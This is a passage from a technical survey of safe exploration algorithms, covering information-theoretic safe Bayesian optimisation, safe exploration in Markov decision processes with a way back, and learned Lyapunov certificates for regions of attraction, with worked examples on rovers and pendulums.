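SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all measure the most uncertain choice on some shortlist. But a very uncertain choice may still reveal little about its neighbours, particularly if readings there are noisy. Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration, or ISE, instead calculates how much a reading at a certified choice x would reveal about whether another choice z is safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* measures the doubt about z by its entropy, which is highest when z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe,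 and falls to zero when the answer is certain. With the threshold at 0, the entropy is approximately

H(z) = ln 2 · exp(−μ(z)² / (π ln 2 · σ(z)²)).

For each pair x and z, ISE computes how far H(z) would fall after a reading at x, averaged over the model's distribution of possible readings. It then measures at the x from the pair with the largest expected fall. The rule for which points ISE may try is still pessimistic, but an average over possible readings replaces the optimistic upper bound. ISE needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a grid.

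Suppose the noise on the five-setting device is 0.1 and neighbouring settings have a correlation of 0.7. A reading at setting 2 would reduce the entropy of setting 1 by about 0.13, and a reading at setting 4 would reduce that of setting 5 by about 0.10. ISE therefore measures setting 2, as StageOpt does. It is a more refined way to expand the region, but it does not check whether the reward justifies the expansion.

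The 2022 guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. If the certified set stops growing, ISE eventually reduces the variance everywhere inside it below any chosen level. The theorem's limit on how long this takes is too large to be useful in practice. It exceeds 10⁸⁰ measurements if safety estimates can be as high as 1, the noise is 0.1 and the target standard deviation is 0.05. A choice whose estimate is 20 standard deviations above the threshold is almost certainly safe, so measuring it again provides practically no information about safety. ISE would return to it only after everything else had become even less informative.

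In experiments on 100 random two-dimensional functions, ISE expanded the region at least as fast over 100 trials as StageOpt's first stage, whichever Lipschitz constant StageOpt used to pick its expanders. But it only matched the simpler imaginary-reading test that Berkenkamp and colleagues used on the quadrotor, so avoiding the Lipschitz constant seems to matter more here than the information measure. ISE had a clearer advantage in nine and ten dimensions when one half of the space was noisier than the other, because its rule accounts for the noise at each point.

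*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) added a search for reward. Its algorithm, ISE-BO, scores each certified choice on how much a reading there would reveal about safety elsewhere, and separately on how much it would reveal about the best reward in the safe region. It tries the choice with the highest score of either kind. For a finite list of choices, the paper proves that ISE-BO eventually certifies the reachable optimum and learns its value to any chosen accuracy, although the limit on the number of trials contains the same exponential term. The safety score still does not depend on reward, so ISE-BO may explore an edge that could not lead to a higher reward.

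Bottero and colleagues drew 50 random two-dimensional problems and ran each algorithm for 100 trials. ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally, whether reward and safety were measured by the same function or by independent ones. A version that used only the reward score, restricted to certified choices, performed about as well as they did when the functions were the same. It did very badly when they were independent, because the edge of the safe region was no longer a likely place for a high reward. Tests that use a single function for both, such as GoOSE's, could miss this failure.

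ISE-BO did better than SafeOpt on a one-dimensional function with a long stretch just above the safety threshold. To reach the optimum, the learner had to measure that stretch very precisely. SafeOpt took longer when its Lipschitz constant was too low or too high. ISE-BO also did better on average over 30 runs in four and six dimensions with uneven noise.

*Transductive Active Learning* links the information measure to reward more directly. The user specifies a target set, which may lie partly outside the certified region, and the algorithm ITL picks the certified choice whose reading would most reduce uncertainty about the function across that set. In safe optimisation, the targets are the choices that might be the optimum, so optimism determines the targets rather than which choice to measure. On the five-setting device, the targets are settings 3, 4 and 5, so ITL gives no weight to what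 a reading would reveal about setting 1.

The theory also shows what measurements inside a fixed region cannot reveal. For ITL, the variance at a target x after n readings is at most

σ²(x) ≤ η²(x) + C·γ/√n,

where γ is the most that n readings inside the region can reveal about the targets, C is a constant, and η²(x) is the variance that would remain if the learner knew the function exactly throughout the region. A smaller target set usually makes γ smaller and learning faster, but no number of readings reduces η². In the stimulator example, exact knowledge of settings 0 and 1 would leave a standard deviation of 0.30 at setting 2 and 0.98 at setting 5, compared with 1 before any trial. A distant optimum is therefore almost as uncertain as before, and the learner has to expand step by step towards it even when it knows where it wants to go.

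ITL is one of the two newer rules that matched or beat SafeOpt in the quadcopter comparison described earlier. That comparison includes a control task, so it is better evidence than GoOSE's test for directing expansion by reward.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled which approach is best. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from 2025, still measures the most uncertain choice among SafeOpt's possible maximisers and expanders. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, from 2026, tunes simulated mobile-network antennas. It starts with data from the most similar antenna, then runs SafeOpt-MC unchanged. This data made the early trials more efficient than with SafeOpt-MC alone, and in one run it created three separate certified regions. The paper compares its method only with SafeOpt-MC, so it cannot show whether a reward-directed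 method would have saved as many trials. This matters because testing one antenna setting can take a day.

Stenger and colleagues consider the lack of standard control benchmarks a significant gap in Bayesian optimisation generally, and have started a small public collection of tuning tasks called TuneControl. Until someone runs these algorithms on the same tasks with the same certification rule, engineers have to choose between them based on the purpose of the tuning. Full expansion makes sense when the map of safe settings is itself useful, for example when a clinic will later pursue other goals with the same patient. If only the best setting matters and every trial takes a lot of time or money, GoOSE or ITL is the more promising choice, provided the reward model is good enough to rule out the regions they skip.

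## Safe states must also allow a way back

The methods so far can try any certified setting next, whatever they tried before. A rover, however, has to drive to each place it measures, and its position limits where it can go afterwards. It can therefore get stuck in a safe state if every way out is unsafe.

### A pit in a grid

The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward, and a rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, based only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A state is reachable from a set if safe moves lead from the set to that state, and returnable if safe moves lead from that state back to the set.

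Take a rover on nine cells with these heights:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Middle | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| South | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The rover can drop any distance without damage, but it tips over if it climbs more than one level in a single move. It can safely enter the middle cell from all four sides and stand there, but every exit is a two-level climb. A learner that checks only whether the next move and the next state are safe will drive in and be unable to leave.

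If the eastern cell is lowered to 2, the rover can leave the pit by climbing to 2 and then to 3, so the pit is returnable. The learner may enter the pit only if it has already confirmed that this ramp exists, which it can do from the rim if it can observe the heights of adjacent cells. Certifying one state therefore depends on the learner's information about every state on the way back. For a machine under a fixed controller, the region of attraction plays a similar role, since it contains the states from which that controller returns the machine to its target.

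### Safety as the chance of getting home

Most exploration algorithms for MDPs assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. No mistake is then final, and the algorithm can simply favour states it has rarely visited. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They define safety as the ability to return. An agent leaves its home state s₀, explores until a random recall time, and then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level ρ if there is a return policy for which

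Pr(the agent gets back to s₀) ≥ ρ.

The probability covers both chance in the moves and the agent's uncertainty about which MDP it is in.

Moldovan and Abbeel reject three simpler definitions of safety. One would ban unsafe states and actions and allow all others, but we can't always label a state or action safe or unsafe without knowing how often the policy uses it. Suppose a ledge gives way on one crossing in ten. One trip out and back succeeds with probability 0.81, and two trips with probability 0.66. If the required probability of success is 0.8, the ledge is safe enough for one trip but not for two.

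The return policy has to be chosen without knowing which of the possible MDPs is the true one, so it is not enough for a way back to exist. For example, a rover in a valley with two exits, one of them a dead end it could never leave, has a way back but may not know which exit to take.

Checking for a way back in the agent's average model is also not enough. Suppose a gate on the only way home has an 80% chance of being permanently open and is otherwise permanently locked. In the average model, each attempt has an 80% chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying is sure to get through, but its real chance is 80% however many times it tries.

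The definition that remains after these objections is hard to compute with. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this using 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether true and false values can be chosen to satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. They turn the list into an MDP in which the way home has one stage per clause. At each stage the agent picks one of three states, one per term, and can move on only if that term is true. The agent considers all truth values equally likely. If it leaves home and waits at the far end, it has some chance of returning if and only if all the clauses can be true together.

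A fast general test for safe policies would therefore also solve 3SAT. This makes the problem NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in its size. Moldovan and Abbeel state that it is hard to decide whether any safe policy exists. In their construction, however, the agent can always stay at home, so their argument shows that it is hard to check whether a given policy is safe.

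Their solution is a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It uses the average model but adds a penalty for each move with an uncertain outcome:

penalty(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′) − E[P(s′)])], summed over the possible next states s′.

Here P(s′) is the unknown probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that this calculated chance of return is never higher than the real one. At the gate, the penalty is −0.32 per attempt, which reduces the calculated chance of getting home from 1 to 0.6. The real chance is 0.8, so the calculated risk of failure, 0.4, is twice the real one. Moldovan and Abbeel also found that the penalty in their grid experiments was twice as large as necessary.

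The algorithm first finds the best return policy, which gives a lower bound on the chance of getting home from each state. It then looks for the most informative exploration policy that keeps the overall bound above ρ. Linear programming can solve both steps. Some safe policies fail the stricter test, so the agent may explore less than it safely could.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45 degrees. They measured exploration by how much the entropy, or uncertainty, of its terrain model fell over 15,000 steps.

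| Safety level | Drop in entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so the safety constraint improved exploration instead of slowing it down. Using the average model without the penalty was as bad as having no constraint, even at a safety level of 0.98. The best result came from accepting up to a 30% risk of no return in each plan. The algorithm replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as its new home, so the safety level does not cover the whole mission.

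### SafeMDP

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combined the requirement of a way back with SafeOpt's certified set. In its algorithm, SafeMDP, the learner is given f(s, a), the state that action a leads to from state s. It is not given the safety feature r(s), which must be at least h in every state it visits. A Gaussian process supplies lower and upper bounds on r, as in SafeOpt. If safety depends on the move as well as the state, SafeMDP treats each move as an extra state with its own value of r.

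SafeMDP uses two operators to describe movement. The states that the learner can reach from a set X in one move, together with X itself, are

R_reach(X) = X ∪ { f(s, a) : s in X, a an available action }.

The states in S from which it can get back to X in one move, again together with X, are

R_ret(S, X) = X ∪ { s in S : f(s, a) is in X for some a }.

Repeating the return operator until it adds no new states gives R̄_ret(S, X), which contains every state with a path back to X through S. In the grid with the ramp, let X be the seven cells at height 3. The first application adds the eastern cell and the second adds the pit. Without the ramp, neither application adds the pit.

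At each round, the algorithm applies SafeOpt's certification rule to its previous set, Ŝ_{t−1}, to get a set S_t of states with safe values. It then removes those that the learner cannot enter or leave:

Ŝ_t = S_t ∩ R_reach(Ŝ_{t−1}) ∩ R̄_ret(S_t, Ŝ_{t−1}).

SafeMDP uses SafeOpt's test to find the expanders in Ŝ_t, takes the shortest path through S_t to the one with the widest confidence interval, and measures there.

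Moldovan and Abbeel's hardness result does not apply here because the learner knows where each move leads and is uncertain only about safety values. Treating those values pessimistically gives a yes or no for each state, so the learner can look for a way back with an ordinary graph search. Their objection to sets of safe states does not apply either, because risk does not build up when the learner repeats a move whose outcome is certain.

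The guarantee requires a seed set in which every state can be reached safely from every other. A single state where the rover can stay put is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every visited state then meets the threshold, as in SafeOpt, and the learner can always travel safely between any two states in Ŝ_t. SafeMDP also eventually certifies the whole reachable set for accuracy ε. That set is smaller than SafeOpt's would be for the same safety function, because each expansion keeps only states that the learner can safely reach and return from.

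The limit on the number of measurements has almost the same formula as SafeOpt's, with the original, very large β, so it is just as loose. It also does not count the steps spent driving between measurements, which may far outnumber the measurements. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) addresses the case where the learner does not know in advance where its moves lead.

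### SafeMDP on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre area at the same Martian coordinates, with one-metre cells and four directions of movement. They assumed that the rover could climb 30-degree slopes but set the threshold at a more cautious 25 degrees, which allows a climb of 47 centimetres per metre. The Gaussian process modelled ground height, and the height difference between two cells determined whether a move was safe, so a move could be safe downhill but unsafe in the opposite direction.

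At first, the model's slope estimates were all highly uncertain. Its settings imply a typical height difference of about 89 centimetres between neighbouring cells, nearly twice the permitted climb, so the rover had to gather data about the ground before the model could certify a way back over it.

The rover started on fairly flat ground. One corner of the terrain had a hill it could not climb, and another had a crater it could not leave. Turchetta and colleagues report that SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without entering the crater or attempting the hill. It left some safe ground near the crater unexplored because the model needed more data to certify it.

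They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the return requirement, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it treated everywhere as safe to drive, crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. A rover that moved at random also attempted one. Without expanders, the rover stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

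These comparisons are good evidence that the learner needs both safety tests, but they come from a single piece of terrain. Turchetta and colleagues also fixed β at 2, aiming for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. The paper's formula multiplies the standard deviation by √β, so the bounds extend only 1.4 standard deviations on each side.

### Returning when moves are random

A rover on sand may skid into a cell other than its target. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* extends SafeMDP's operators to such moves, provided the probability of each outcome is known. Let S be the current certified set and I the larger set of states that pass the pessimistic safety test.

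The method first finds the states in I from which some action might lead into S and cannot lead outside I. It adds these states to S and repeats the search until it finds no more. Every state it has collected has a possible way back, but a skid might still take the robot to a state in I that has none. The method therefore replaces I with the collected states and starts again, until no more states drop out. From any remaining state, the robot can keep trying to return without risking a move out of the set.

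The method also checks the way in, adding a new state to the certified set only if the robot can aim for it with a move whose possible outcomes are all returnable. Like GoOSE, it builds a second, optimistic version of the set to decide where to explore.

If the safety bounds hold, the robot can return with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long the return may take. Suppose the ramp out of the pit is icy, and each attempt to climb it succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the rover in the pit. The rover needs ten attempts on average to get out. If the probability were 0.001, return would still be certain in theory, but a rover with power for 100 attempts would have only about a 10% chance of escaping. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter criterion that requires return within a fixed number of steps.

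In other respects the new rule is stricter than theirs. If each attempt on the icy ramp also carried a 0.1% risk of sliding into a crevasse, the rover would have about a 99% chance of getting out. That would satisfy a safety level of 0.98, but *Safe Stochastic Explorer* would rule out the pit.

For continuous states, the method drops the return guarantee. It models the outcome of each move as normally distributed and checks only that arrival is safe with high probability, so the robot can get stuck. Planning a guaranteed return when the continuous dynamics are unknown requires other methods.

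The experiments compare the method with a version of GoOSE that ignores randomness but checks its next intended state and replans if that state looks unsafe. In the grid test, which used eight maps, a simulated ground robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise moved diagonally to one side or the other. The continuous test used the same maps. In the third test, a simulated arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any of them more than about 18 degrees.

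| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | GoOSE version | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous, 425 trials | GoOSE version | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | The same, with shrinking β | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Containers, 55 trials | GoOSE version | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less assumed noise | 81.8% | 3.6% |
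| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more assumed noise | 76.4% | 0% |

The grid test, the only one with the return guarantee, gave the clearest result, with no violations in 80 trials. That is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3.7%. In the continuous test, almost a quarter of the standard method's runs neither reached the goal nor broke the limit. Shrinking β whenever the robot ran out of targets let many of these runs reach the goal but caused more violations. The paper attributes most of the violations and failures to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

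In the container tests, the arm had no model of how each object would respond to a push, so the method treated the response as random movement. The user had to choose how much randomness to assume, and a slightly higher value eliminated the violations but also reduced the number of successes. On a real Franka arm, the method pushed past weighted crisp cans in two layouts without tipping any beyond the limit. This was an easy comparison because the other controller headed straight for the goal and ignored the cans.

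## Lyapunov functions as certificates of a safe region

SafeMDP uses a graph search to find a rover's ways back on a grid, but a learner cannot do this for a pendulum, whose angle and speed vary continuously. Control engineers instead use a Lyapunov function, a function v of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If v falls at every step, the system returns to the target, and we can prove this without computing its path.

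### Why a decreasing level set is safe

Let f(x, a) be the next state when the system takes action a in state x, and let π(x) be the action that the policy picks there. The level set V(c) contains every state with v(x) ≤ c. Lyapunov's theorem requires that

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every state in V(c) except the target. V(c) is then a region of attraction: from any state in it, the policy keeps the system inside and brings it to the target.

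The first half of the proof shows that a system that starts in V(c) never leaves it. A state in V(c) has a value of at most c, and the next state has a lower value, so the next state is also in V(c). The same holds for every state after that.

We still have to show that the system does not stall before it gets close to the target. The values of v keep falling but cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit. Suppose this limit were 0.2. The system would then stay forever in the part of V(c) where v is at least 0.2. If v and the dynamics are continuous and V(c) is closed and bounded, the decrease per step has a smallest value on that part, say 0.001. After enough steps, v would fall below 0.2, contradicting the assumption. The same argument excludes every other positive limit, so v approaches zero and the state approaches the target.

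The decrease has to hold on the whole level set. Suppose v(x) = |x| and the system moves from 2 to −1.5, then from −1.5 to −5. The value falls in the first step, but state 2 is not safe because the value rises in the second. Checking the decrease on all of V(2) would reveal the problem, since V(2) also contains −1.5.

### Learning the region for a fixed controller

An engineer who knows the dynamics exactly can calculate the largest suitable level set. If the model is slightly wrong, the calculated region may include states from which the real machine falls over. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) correct the model with measurements taken inside the part of the region they have already certified.

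They keep the controller fixed and treat time as continuous, so v must have a negative rate of change instead of a lower value after each step. The dynamics are the sum of a known model and an unknown error, which they describe with a Gaussian process. For a system with one state variable, the rate of change of v is

v′(x) · (known model + unknown error).

The rate is linear in the error, so the Gaussian process for the error also gives a Gaussian process for the rate, with standard deviation |v′(x)|·σ(x). The algorithm computes an upper bound on the rate at each point of a grid and finds the largest level set in which all these bounds are negative by a sufficient margin. It then measures the dynamics at the state in this set where σ is largest, and repeats.

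Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. The pendulum weighed 150 grams, and the motor was too weak to recover it from a tilt of more than 30 degrees. The known model left out friction and made the pendulum 50 grams too light. The learner started with a seed set of angles up to 5 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second.

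The region calculated from the wrong model alone was larger than the true one and included unsafe states. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true one but was smaller than it could have been, partly because of the safety margin for the grid.

### Changing the policy as the region grows

A fixed controller limits how far the region can grow, so *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) lets the policy change during learning. It also switches to discrete time. Each measurement covers a single step and records the state that followed a given state and action, whereas each trial in the SafeOpt quadrotor experiments scored a complete manoeuvre with one controller.

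The Gaussian process predicts the next state as μ(x, a), with a total uncertainty σ(x, a) summed over the state variables. Let L_v be the Lipschitz constant of v. If the confidence bounds hold, the value after one step lies within

v(μ(x, a)) ± L_v·β·σ(x, a).

Call the upper end of this interval u(x, a). The policy should make u lower than v(x) at every state in the level set, but no computer can check infinitely many states one by one. The algorithm uses a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, and applies a stricter test at the grid points:

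u(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv·τ, with L_Δv = L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v.

L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The margin L_Δv·τ accounts for the states between grid points. Moving a distance τ from a grid point changes the action by at most L_π·τ, so state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)·τ. This changes the value after the step by at most L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ and the value before the step by at most L_v·τ. The margin is the sum of these two bounds.

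The algorithm collects every state-action pair that passes the test. From these pairs it chooses the policy that gives the largest certified level set, V(c_n), in which the chosen action passes at every grid state. A new policy can therefore enlarge the region without new data if its action lowers v at a state where the old action did not.

To learn more, the algorithm also has to try actions that the policy would not choose. It may try action a in state x if x is in V(c_n) and

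u(x, a) ≤ c_n.

This condition is weaker than the decrease test. The action may take the system further from the target as long as the next state is still in V(c_n), because the current policy serves as the backup policy and can bring the system back from there. Among the pairs that meet the condition, the algorithm measures the one with the widest interval for the value after the step, then updates the model and starts again.

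### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a system has one state variable, which moves from x to 0.5x plus an unknown error under the current policy. With v(x) = |x|, L_Δv = 3 and τ = 0.01, the margin is 0.03. Suppose also that the data limit the error to 0.05 within a distance of 1 from the target. Beyond that distance the learner has no measurements, and the limit rises by 1 for each additional unit.

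| Distance from target | Upper bound after one step | Must be below | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | no |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 | yes |
| 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.97 | yes |
| 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.77 | yes |
| 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.87 | no |

The test passes at distances between about 0.16 and 1.84. It fails further out because the dynamics there are too uncertain. It fails closer to the target because v is so small that it cannot fall by more than the error and the margin together. A finer grid would move the inner limit from 0.16 towards 0.10, but not below 0.10 while the error could be as large as 0.05.

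Certifying the states nearest the target therefore depends on the seed assumption that an initial policy already brings the system back to the target from every state in some small set around it. If this set extends to a distance of 0.2, the learner can certify every state up to a distance of 1.84. Without the assumption, the test still proves that the system stays within 0.16 of the target once it is there, because from a distance of 0.16 it moves to at most 0.13. But the test does not show that the system ever reaches the target.

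Suppose the learner now takes measurements that extend the error limit of 0.05 to a distance of 1.8. The test then passes at distances up to about 3.44. The region nearly doubles, even though every measurement was inside the old one, because the policy halves the distance at each step, which allows a larger error further out.

The example also shows why exploratory actions can be bolder than the policy's. From x = 1, the policy takes the system to at most 0.55. If an extra push adds 1.2 to the next state and the error limit stays the same, the system could reach 1.75. This fails the decrease test, but 1.75 is inside the certified region, so the learner may try the push.

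### The exploration theorem and its oracle

The theorem covers an idealised version of the algorithm that, like the original SafeOpt, extends safety from one pair to its neighbours with Lipschitz constants and intersects its confidence intervals. The theorem assumes that B limits the RKHS norm of the model error and that β follows the formula that Berkenkamp and colleagues used for SafeOpt-MC. With probability at least 1 − δ, three statements then hold:

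1. V(c_n) always lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
2. No exploratory action takes the system out of that region.
3. After a finite number of measurements n*, the algorithm has certified at least as much as an oracle that knows the result of each safe step to within ε. It never certifies more than an oracle with exact knowledge would.

The oracle starts from the same seed set and has the same Lyapunov function, Lipschitz constants and grid. At each round it lists the pairs it can prove to lower v, chooses the best possible policy and finds the largest level set. It then adds the pairs that cannot take the system out of this set, and repeats until nothing changes. The final set is equivalent to SafeOpt's reachable set. An algorithm that matches the oracle may still miss part of the region of attraction, because a different Lyapunov function might certify more.

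The number n* is the smallest for which

n*/(β²γ) ≥ C·q·L_v²·(|R| + 1)/ε²,

where q is the number of state variables, |R| is the number of pairs that the exact oracle certifies, and C is the same constant as for SafeOpt. The published theorem has L_v² in the denominator, but the steps of its proof put it in the numerator, as here. This is also what we would expect, since a steeper v turns a given uncertainty about the state into a larger uncertainty about v.

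Like SafeOpt's limit, this one is far too high to be useful in practice. With two state variables, 10,000 reachable pairs, L_v = 1 and the other values from the earlier SafeOpt-MC calculation, it exceeds 200 million measurements. Without the avoidable factor |R| + 1, it would be about 22,000.

The proof builds the seed assumption into the initial confidence intervals. It assumes that v falls by more than the grid margin for each pair in the seed set. This cannot be true at the target, where v is zero and would have to become negative. Safety near the target therefore depends on the claim that the initial policy brings the system back. A later policy that acts differently there needs a separate proof that it also brings the system back.

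### The algorithm that ran on the pendulum

Finding the policy with the largest certified level set is intractable in general. The implemented algorithm first improves a neural network policy by gradient descent, then finds the largest level set that passes the test for this policy. If the region has shrunk, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy. It uses the Gaussian process directly to certify new pairs. It tries only actions close to those of the current policy, since very different ones are unlikely to help the region grow.

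Berkenkamp and colleagues state that this version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee. However, they also fix β at 2 in the experiment, so the decrease holds with high probability at each state separately, but not jointly across all states. The theorem's safety guarantee therefore no longer applies, as in the SafeOpt tests described earlier.

The implemented algorithm is pessimistic about safety but, unlike SafeOpt, makes no optimistic assumptions. It trains its policy on the predicted cost plus a penalty based on the worst plausible value of v. It measures the pair with the most uncertain result, whether or not a favourable result could enlarge the region or lower the cost.

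The experiment again used a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque and a model that had too low a mass and no friction. The initial policy was the best one for this wrong model. It applied too little torque, so its region of attraction was small. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units.

After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger than the initial one and lay inside the true region of attraction of the new policy. The new policy also brought the pendulum upright much more effectively than the initial policy, and the pendulum never fell during learning. Each data point is a single step, so 50 of them are far less experience than 50 quadrotor flights. But the experiment used one simulated machine with two state variables and compared the learned policy only with the initial one, so it shows only that the method can work, not how often it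 does.

### What the method takes for granted

The theory requires someone to supply v. For a mechanical system the energy is a good candidate. The pendulum experiment used the total future cost under the policy, which reinforcement learning computes anyway. If r is the cost of one step, then

v(x) = r(x, π(x)) + v(f(x, π(x))),

so v falls by r at each step, provided that r is positive everywhere except at the target. This is no longer automatic when later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.98, v falls only where the cost of the current step is more than 2% of v(x). The calculation also uses the learned model instead of the real system. The future cost is therefore only a candidate, and the grid test has to confirm it. If the other assumptions hold, a poor candidate makes the certified region smaller but does not make it unsafe.

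The dynamics must also be deterministic. The method allows for noise in the measurements but not for disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that change where the system goes. If disturbances are small and bounded, the system may stay near the target without settling there. If they are normally distributed, a large enough one eventually pushes the system out of any bounded region.

The exploration theorems also assume that the learner can reach any state in the certified region to take a measurement. The policy only brings the system towards the target, so reaching a particular angle at a particular speed takes some other controller, and some combinations may be impossible to reach. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledged this in both papers. They suggested restricting measurements to states that the system can safely reach, but did not include this restriction in their theorems.

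The grid is the main obstacle to using the method on machines with many state variables. A quadrotor moving in a vertical plane has six, so with 100 values for each it needs a trillion grid points. One moving freely has twelve and needs 10²⁴. The check can be slow because the last certified policy stays safe while the computer works on the next one, but no computer can check 10²⁴ points. Berkenkamp and colleagues proposed a grid that is fine only where necessary. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still lists the need for an initial safe policy, overcautious bounds and poor scaling as obstacles to this approach.

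### Learning the Lyapunov function

A badly shaped v can leave out much of the safe region. The level sets of a quadratic function are ellipses, for example, and the largest ellipse that fits inside a long, bent region covers only part of it. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) adapt the shape by learning v. Their function is the squared length of a neural network's output, v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x). They build the network so that its output is zero only at the target, which makes v positive everywhere else regardless of training.

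Training starts from the largest level set that passes the grid test. The algorithm samples states from a somewhat larger level set and simulates the policy from each one. A sampled state is safe if its trajectory ends up inside the certified set, because the policy brings the system to the target from there. The algorithm then adjusts the network so that its level set includes the safe states and excludes the others, and repeats the grid test.

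On a simulated pendulum, the learned function certified most of the true region after 18 rounds, covering more than either a quadratic function or a sixth-degree polynomial did. The polynomial's certified region was small because the method for finding it could not account for the motor's torque limit. Richards and colleagues do not guarantee that the learned function's region will keep growing or ever fill the true one. It can shrink when, after an update, v no longer decreases at some states, especially near the target, where v is almost flat.

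This training would not be safe on a real machine, because it starts the system in states outside the certified region. Richards and colleagues used known, simulated dynamics. They suggest that a learner could simulate the system from these states with the Gaussian process's mean estimate and use its confidence bounds only for the final test. An error in the simulation would produce a badly shaped v, but the test would still prevent the learner from certifying unsafe states.

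*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) learns the controller together with the Lyapunov function. A solver searches the region for states where the function fails to decrease, and training continues with these counterexamples until the solver finds no more. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Zhou and others with extending this approach to unknown dynamics by learning a model of the system and using Lipschitz bounds to transfer the proof from the model to the real system.

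### Larger regions and harder proofs

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that the 2020 method does not ensure that the controller holds the system still at the target, so the method's proof of convergence is unsound. Their method also learns v and the controller together for known dynamics. It trains on states inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and enlarges the training area as simulated paths travel further. A second stage removes counterexamples.

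The table shows the average volume of the resulting regions and the strongest check that each passed.

| System | State variables | Best earlier volume | New volume | Strongest check of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | proof, 4 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | proof, 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | search found no counterexample |
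| Quadrotor in space | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | sampled paths all converged |

The regions became much larger, but the evidence for them is weaker for systems with more variables. For the planar quadrotor, the verifier took 58 hours to prove only that the system cannot leave one level set. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million paths, and all of them reached the target, but longer searches often still found states where v did not decrease.

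Their other tests also show how little sampled paths prove about v. After the first training stage alone, the sampled paths for the pole on a cart converged in every run, but none of the resulting functions passed a search for counterexamples. A counterexample means that v cannot serve as a certificate there, but not that the system will fall, since v can rise briefly on a path that still leads to the target.

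Even the formal proofs leave out a small level set around the target. As in the one-dimensional example, they show that the system enters this set and stays in it, but not that it reaches the target. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method that also certifies convergence to the target for every state in the verified region.

Under lasting disturbances, a controller can guarantee only that the system settles near the target. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, handle disturbances whose size has a known limit at each state. They add the disturbance's worst-case effect to the rate of change of v and require the total to be negative everywhere outside a small ball around the target. They tested this on six simulated systems, including a planar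 quadrotor and a robot arm. A Gaussian process's error bound also varies with the state, so a safe learner might be able to use it as the limit in the same test, though the paper does not learn the limit from data.

Verification is still the limiting step. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability the central obstacle to verifying systems with neural network controllers. They say that methods that split the problem into many cases cannot handle large networks, while methods that push bounds through the network step by step lose too much precision. Their algorithm combines the two and improves considerably on earlier results. A safe learner needs faster proofs even more than an engineer verifying a finished controller does, because it has to repeat the proof each time it changes its policy.

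### Expanding without a Lyapunov function

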